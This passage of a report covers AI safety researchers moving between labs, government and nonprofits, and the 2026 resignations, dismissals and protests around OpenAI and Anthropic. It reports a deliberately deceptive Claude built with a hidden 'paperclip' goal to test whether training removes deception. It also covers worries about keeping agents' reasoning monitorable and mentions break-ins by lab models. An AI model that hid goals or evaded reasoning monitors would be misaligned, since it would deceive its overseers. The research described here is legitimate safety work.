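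The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. In either account, he had no chance to start research or hire anyone. The agenda he had worked on stayed with Leike's team at Anthropic.

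Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, became director of CAISI and resigned about three months later. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* also reports that the White House left CAISI out of a major programme on AI and cybersecurity that July. CAISI kept testing Chinese models throughout, so its staff could do at least some of their work without stable leadership. Its influence seems to have depended more on the White House than on its director.

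Christiano also had a tie to Anthropic before he joined the same institute in 2024, and the Biden administration accepted him. The administration that removed Burns was in a dispute with Anthropic. Researchers who leave a lab for the US government now have to consider that they could lose their new job within days because of their former employer. If that discourages them, the government will find it harder to recruit people who know how labs train and test their models.

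### Spreading methods or concentrating the field

The table compares the moves. The last column is a judgement about what would probably have happened if the people had stayed.

| Move | Research | What happened to it | If they had stayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI staff found Anthropic, 2021 | Human feedback | Split between both companies | Much the same |
| Olah to Anthropic, 2021 | Interpretability | Moved, later restarted at OpenAI | Slower progress |
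| Christiano to ARC, 2021 | Finding out what a model knows | Moved, then stayed at ARC | Probably no such programme for years |
| Barnes's group leaves ARC, 2023 | Tests for dangerous abilities | Moved to METR | Much the same |
| Leike to Anthropic, 2024 | Supervising stronger models | Split between both companies | Similar work, but better coordinated at OpenAI |
| Sutskever to Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Supervising stronger models | Unknown | Unknown |
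| Irving to AISI, 2024 | Debate | Split between DeepMind and AISI | No debate programme in government |
| Irving to Resolution, 2026 | Debate | Mostly moved | Much less money |
| Scandinaro to OpenAI, 2026 | Assessing severe risks | Stayed in place | Much the same |
| Burns to CAISI, 2026 | Supervising stronger models | Stayed at Anthropic | Much the same |

Research that needs a frontier model tends to split when its leader leaves, because the old employer keeps the model, the code and most of the engineers. Theoretical research is easier to move. Christiano and Irving could work on much the same problems anywhere that provided colleagues and salaries. An agenda also continues more easily after its founder leaves if other people can lead it, as Hilton did at ARC and Barnes did at METR.

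These cases exaggerate the importance of leaders because they include the best-known moves in the field, and people seldom study a team leader's departure that changes nothing. Scandinaro's move may be more typical than Olah's.

Moves between labs have helped spread methods. Neel Nanda worked on interpretability with Olah at Anthropic and then built up the team at Google DeepMind. Mia Glaese was the first author of DeepMind's Sparrow paper, on which Irving was the last author, and she now runs research and safety at OpenAI. But methods can also spread without anyone changing jobs. Most of the papers in these cases were public, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a joint exercise.

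The same moves between labs can also make the labs more alike. Resolution argues that their safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Resolution has an interest in saying so, because it is raising money for different work. Still, Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers supports the complaint, since 63% were about human feedback or interpretability, the two subjects that Anthropic's founders had brought from OpenAI. The companies' commercial interests are probably a more important explanation than the moves.

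Moves out of the labs have made research agendas more varied. ARC, METR and the British Alignment Team each pursued questions that no large lab was studying in the same way. But the people who started them came from a very small circle. The 2017 paper on human feedback and the 2018 paper on debate have seven authors between them, and all except Miljan Martic have founded or led a major employer or programme in the field. Amodei and Tom Brown co-founded Anthropic, Christiano founded ARC, Leike led alignment at two labs, and Irving shaped the British programme before starting Resolution. Shane Legg had already co-founded DeepMind.

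A circle this small makes it easy to agree on a joint project, as Irving and Brown-Cohen did while working for different employers. It also means a mistaken assumption from 2017 or 2018 could have spread to most of the field's main institutions. Barnes and Christiano found the flaw in debate themselves, which suggests insiders can criticise their own ideas, but outsiders might have asked different questions.

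Resolution hopes to grow to 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years, which would be 7% to 13% of McAleese's 2025 count of the technical field. It argues that researchers in one building can combine their ideas much faster than organisations that share results every six months. If superintelligence arrives in three years, separate organisations would share results only about six times.

Resolution plans to let several research directors, all reporting to Irving, choose their own topics and staff so that its groups keep some independence from one another. It also intends to hire mainly experienced researchers, and concedes that this may worsen the shortage of people who can found other organisations. It has no plans to train juniors who still need a lot of supervision, so other employers would have to do that with fewer senior staff.

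## What people who left the labs have said

Irving and his colleagues changed employers to do more of the same research. Others have left AI labs because they objected to how their employer behaved, and some have published their reasons. Their letters, essays and interviews are more reliable on what the writers saw at work than on what other teams were doing or how dangerous AI will become.

### OpenAI in 2024

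In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. The company had reportedly dismissed two of them, the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The others included Sutskever, Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance.

Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the Superalignment team had been struggling to get computing power. Kahn's sources later said the same, so his is one of the better-supported complaints.

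Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16, a loss of about 47%. He suspected that many of those who left shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and wasn't ready for it. He told Fortune there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

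Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April, so he made his August estimate as an outsider, and he said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. In October, Fortune (2024) wrote that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August, which looks like the same estimate rather than a second count.

Kokotajlo also helped reveal one reason so few former employees had criticised OpenAI. Since at least 2019, the company had asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to disparage it. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which were often most of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign and told a reporter at Vox. After the story appeared in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back such shares from anyone, and the company released most former employees from the agreements.

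The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were content. Even afterwards, former employees may have avoided criticizing OpenAI for fear of being unable to sell their shares. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, claimed that in July 2025 the company could still forbid them to sell.

Anthropic had a similar dispute over its severance agreements. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum discussion critical of the company, reports that some of these agreements contained concealed non-disparagement clauses, and that Anthropic changed course only after the criticism of OpenAI. A co-founder had described the agreements as ambiguous, but the discussion cites former employees who said the clauses were explicit.

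Resignations continued at a slower pace. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, had left OpenAI and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble.

### Resignations in 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026 over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Users tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers. In an essay for the New York Times, Hitzig argued that selling advertisements on top of those conversations would give OpenAI a reason to influence users in ways nobody yet understands. OpenAI had previously said it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue, but it did not answer questions from Scripps News.

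Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* calls the letter cryptic and says it gave no specific reason for leaving. The letter names no decision by Anthropic, so the company has little to confirm or deny.

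Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, which makes models more capable. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to reach superintelligence before someone less careful did.

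Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the competitive pressure, but as Stanciuc points out, he didn't call it fake. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview, adds that he had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. He had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

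Two senior researchers who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). These replies are stronger evidence about opinion inside Anthropic than Coxon's posts, because Hubinger and Marks work on alignment and still had jobs to lose.

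An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the company had always been open about the risks and had some of the best safeguards in the industry. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said it supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. Coxon also wanted a coordinated slowdown, and he and Anthropic mainly disagreed about whether it is responsible to keep building until one exists. The scaling policy was a weak answer to him because in February Anthropic had removed the policy's promise to pause unilaterally.

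Four days later, Josh Engels announced that he had left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR. He had enjoyed the work and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that there was "a terrifying chance" of AI causing immense harm within five years, and that researchers needed more time to learn how aligned current systems are. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) presents the move as following Coxon's, but Engels had left three weeks before announcing it, when Coxon had not yet resigned, so Coxon may have influenced when Engels spoke but not his decision to leave.

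At METR, Engels planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether the field is on track to solve alignment. His former colleague Bilal Chughtai, who had also worked on AGI safety and alignment, announced his resignation on 14 September. Chughtai asked companies to slow down and coordinate, and said his next job would be to help more people work on catastrophic risks, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). Neither man accused Google DeepMind of a particular failure, and Google does not appear to have responded to them publicly.

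David Robinson's essay in the Atlantic on 3 October is more specific. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He wasn't an alignment researcher, but he probably saw more of how the company prepares a release than most researchers do.

Robinson objected mainly to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. He argued that labs should work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues had ever had experience making aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted new science before companies build much more capable systems, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that such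 systems behave well when people aren't watching.

OpenAI told The Indian Express (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*) that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Its slowdown in August supports the second claim. The statement doesn't address the point about outside expertise, which OpenAI could rebut by naming people it has hired from those industries.

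Former colleagues argued about Robinson's essay in posts quoted by thezvi. Miles Brundage regretted helping to spread the phrase "iterative deployment" because it had become an excuse for releasing products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that if AI is now too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this by deploying it. Joshua Achiam said Robinson's main criticism was correct and described him as sober, productive and without fixed opinions about existential risk.

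Robinson thought he should have stayed at OpenAI and pushed for change, but he found it next to impossible at the speed the company was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", so that people can still check an AI agent's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

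Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

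The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly, and they asked the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

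OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the letter that the whole industry needs to commit to monitorability. They would not describe the breach because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

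Much of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job may have required him to give METR sensitive material, and he may still have broken a rule about how to do it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, thought the stated reasons were weak and probably a pretext, because they differed from person to person even though OpenAI held all three meetings at the same time. But simultaneous meetings would also be normal at the end of a single investigation, and Wiblin cites later Wall Street Journal reporting that the dismissals grew out of a leak inquiry.

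Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret. But he asked what type of information could justify such a damaging step, and considered this crucial to know, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026, in Chinese). Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the three deserved to lose their jobs.

Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and METR is one of the four organisations in the embedded assessments OpenAI announced in November. The effect on employees is harder to observe, because someone who decides not to raise a concern leaves no public record.

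Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the somewhat similar dismissals in 2024 followed an internal power struggle and that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI has not published enough evidence in any of these cases to show whether the critics lost their jobs because of their criticism or for another reason.

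### Who is heard

The press often describes the people who resigned in 2026 as AI safety researchers, but fewer than half of those below did safety research.

| Person | Employer | Work | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Safeguards research | None specified |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Other research | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Pretraining | Race to self-improving AI |
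| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | AGI safety research | High stakes, too little time |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | AGI safety research | AI developing too fast |
| Robert O'Callahan | Google | Chips for AI | AI developing too fast |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | Safety reports and policy | Poor safety culture |

According to thezvi, O'Callahan liked the job and the people but did not want to help make AI faster and cheaper. People in that position can explain why they no longer want to contribute, but they have no special knowledge of whether alignment research is working.

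People who leave quietly or happily get much less attention. calv.info's *Reflections on OpenAI*, by a former employee who had come from a business software company, praises OpenAI for deciding quickly and changing direction as soon as it learns something new. Robinson saw similar speed and thought it was dangerous. Journalists have a reason to prefer Robinson's account, since danger is more newsworthy.

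Former employees don't all want the same things either. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction was again distracting from present dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that both companies used Coxon's post to advertise their own caution before selling shares.

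Some readers of Robinson's essay also objected that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold, because it is easier to act on principle after getting rich. This is a fair request, but money can distort testimony in both directions, since a person who still holds shares loses money if the criticism damages the company. Kokotajlo expected to lose his shares when he refused to sign, which is good evidence that he was sincere but not that his forecasts were accurate.

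Some people still at the labs have spoken up too. In July 2026, employees of several labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls for tools that would make it possible to slow down automated AI development. A copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers (roughly a tenth of its staff), OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later passed 1,300. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed.

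The letter is better evidence than seven resignations of how common such worries are, although it also overrepresents people who feel strongly. A worried employee is evidently far more likely to sign a letter than to quit. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that current employees are discouraged from talking about extinction, mostly by workplace culture and sometimes by a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. If so, even the number of signatures understates how many employees are worried.

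These accounts can't be used to calculate a rate of departure, because the labs don't publish how many people work on their safety teams or how many leave. Engels and Chughtai would be 5% to 7% of a Google DeepMind team of 30 to 40 people. If 10% of such a team left in an ordinary year, it would lose three or four people, so these two departures could be normal turnover with unusually public explanations. Others may have left without posting about it on X.

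The figures for OpenAI as a whole don't give a retention rate for safety staff. Business Insider counted twelve executives, and The Next Web adds that at least seven OpenAI researchers went to Meta in 2025, but The Next Web gives no total to compare them with. Many people leave for a better offer rather than over safety. Kokotajlo's 14 out of 30 is still the closest thing to a published retention figure for a safety team, and it describes one company more than two years ago. Ordinary turnover would have to be unusually high to explain a loss that large.

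### Should worried researchers work at a lab?

Coxon urged lab researchers to consider whether to keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions. Hubinger and Marks share much of Coxon's fear but have stayed at the labs. People in the field have had this argument since at least the founding of Anthropic.

Access to capable models is one reason for researchers to stay at a lab. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a meeting at which Hubinger planned a deceptive version of Claude. The model would appear to follow an ordinary goal while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and the team would then check whether RLHF removed the deception. Jared Kaplan warned that the deception might disappear in training because it is inefficient. The team had to train the model to find out,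 and few people outside a lab could train one as capable as Claude at the time.

This reason has weakened for some kinds of research. Outsiders can now run such experiments on good open models, and METR has studied the companies' internal systems. But outside evaluators often rely on someone inside the company. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Korbak's help. If every concerned researcher had refused to work at OpenAI, METR would have had to depend on someone there who cared less about the result.

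A second reason to take the job is that it gives a person a kind of influence only employees have. Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, because this would make it harder to keep and recruit people. Staff can therefore achieve a lot by objecting loudly and sometimes by resigning in public. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign led OpenAI to change its agreements within weeks. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 partly in response to employees' concerns, though the break-ins by their models must also have been a powerful reason.

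Defenders of lab work add that engineers who build models may take the risks more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who is worried. They also point out that a lab will fill the post anyway, perhaps with somebody less careful. How much the second point matters depends on the job. A lab can quickly replace one of many pretraining engineers, but a person who can find flaws in a safety argument is harder to replace.

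Opponents reply that respected safety researchers lend the company their reputations. The company can then use their work to reassure customers, argue against strict laws and attract idealistic engineers. Coxon's career is a small example, since Anthropic's reputation for safety attracted him and he then worked on making its models more capable. Opponents also fear that researchers end up free to study risks but unable to change the schedule. Robinson's account and the Superalignment team's failure to get its computing power both support this concern.

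Safety research can also speed up capabilities, which was an issue in the long argument over RLHF. The reasoning that keeps individuals in the job also closely resembles that of the companies, which Marks says keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. If every firm and employee reasons this way, nobody stops, even if most would prefer to.

The case for working at a lab is strongest for a researcher who needs the company's models, works on a method that other labs could also use, and is free to speak publicly. It is much weaker for someone who designs faster chips or trains larger models and hopes to be a good influence. Neither side has measured the effects it relies on, so nobody knows how much a lab's safety staff slow it down or how many capabilities researchers they help attract, and a few memorable cases can't settle either question.

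### The November 2026 statement about Anthropic

The complaint about lending credibility became a public campaign on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, weakening its own safety promises and lobbying for rules that suited it.

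The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that at least 80 prominent people had signed the petition, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* also lists Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, and notes that some signers want AI to advance faster. The best-known signers come from outside Anthropic, so unlike Coxon, they were judging the company by its public record rather than by what they had seen at work there.

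Readers can check parts of that record. In February, Anthropic did drop its promise to pause on its own. It also told investors that each version of Claude helps build the next, in a "virtuous cycle" that could give it an advantage over competitors. The lobbying charge is more disputed. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. Under that bill, only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and one court in Washington would decide. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

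Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, and it does not appear to have published a detailed reply since. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar criticism in October, after Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft bill, asked what sort of company Anthropic really was. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists the costly choices Amodei cited, including delaying Mythos, supporting export controls and California's AI safety law SB 53, filtering biological information aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and disagreeing with the US military over how it could use Claude.

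Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a good deal by making these choices, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. He concludes that a company can be better than its competitors and still not be careful enough. Amodei's list is a reasonable answer to people who think Anthropic's concern for safety is only marketing, but a weaker one to the signers' main complaint, because a company can make all those sacrifices and still be racing to build AI that improves itself.
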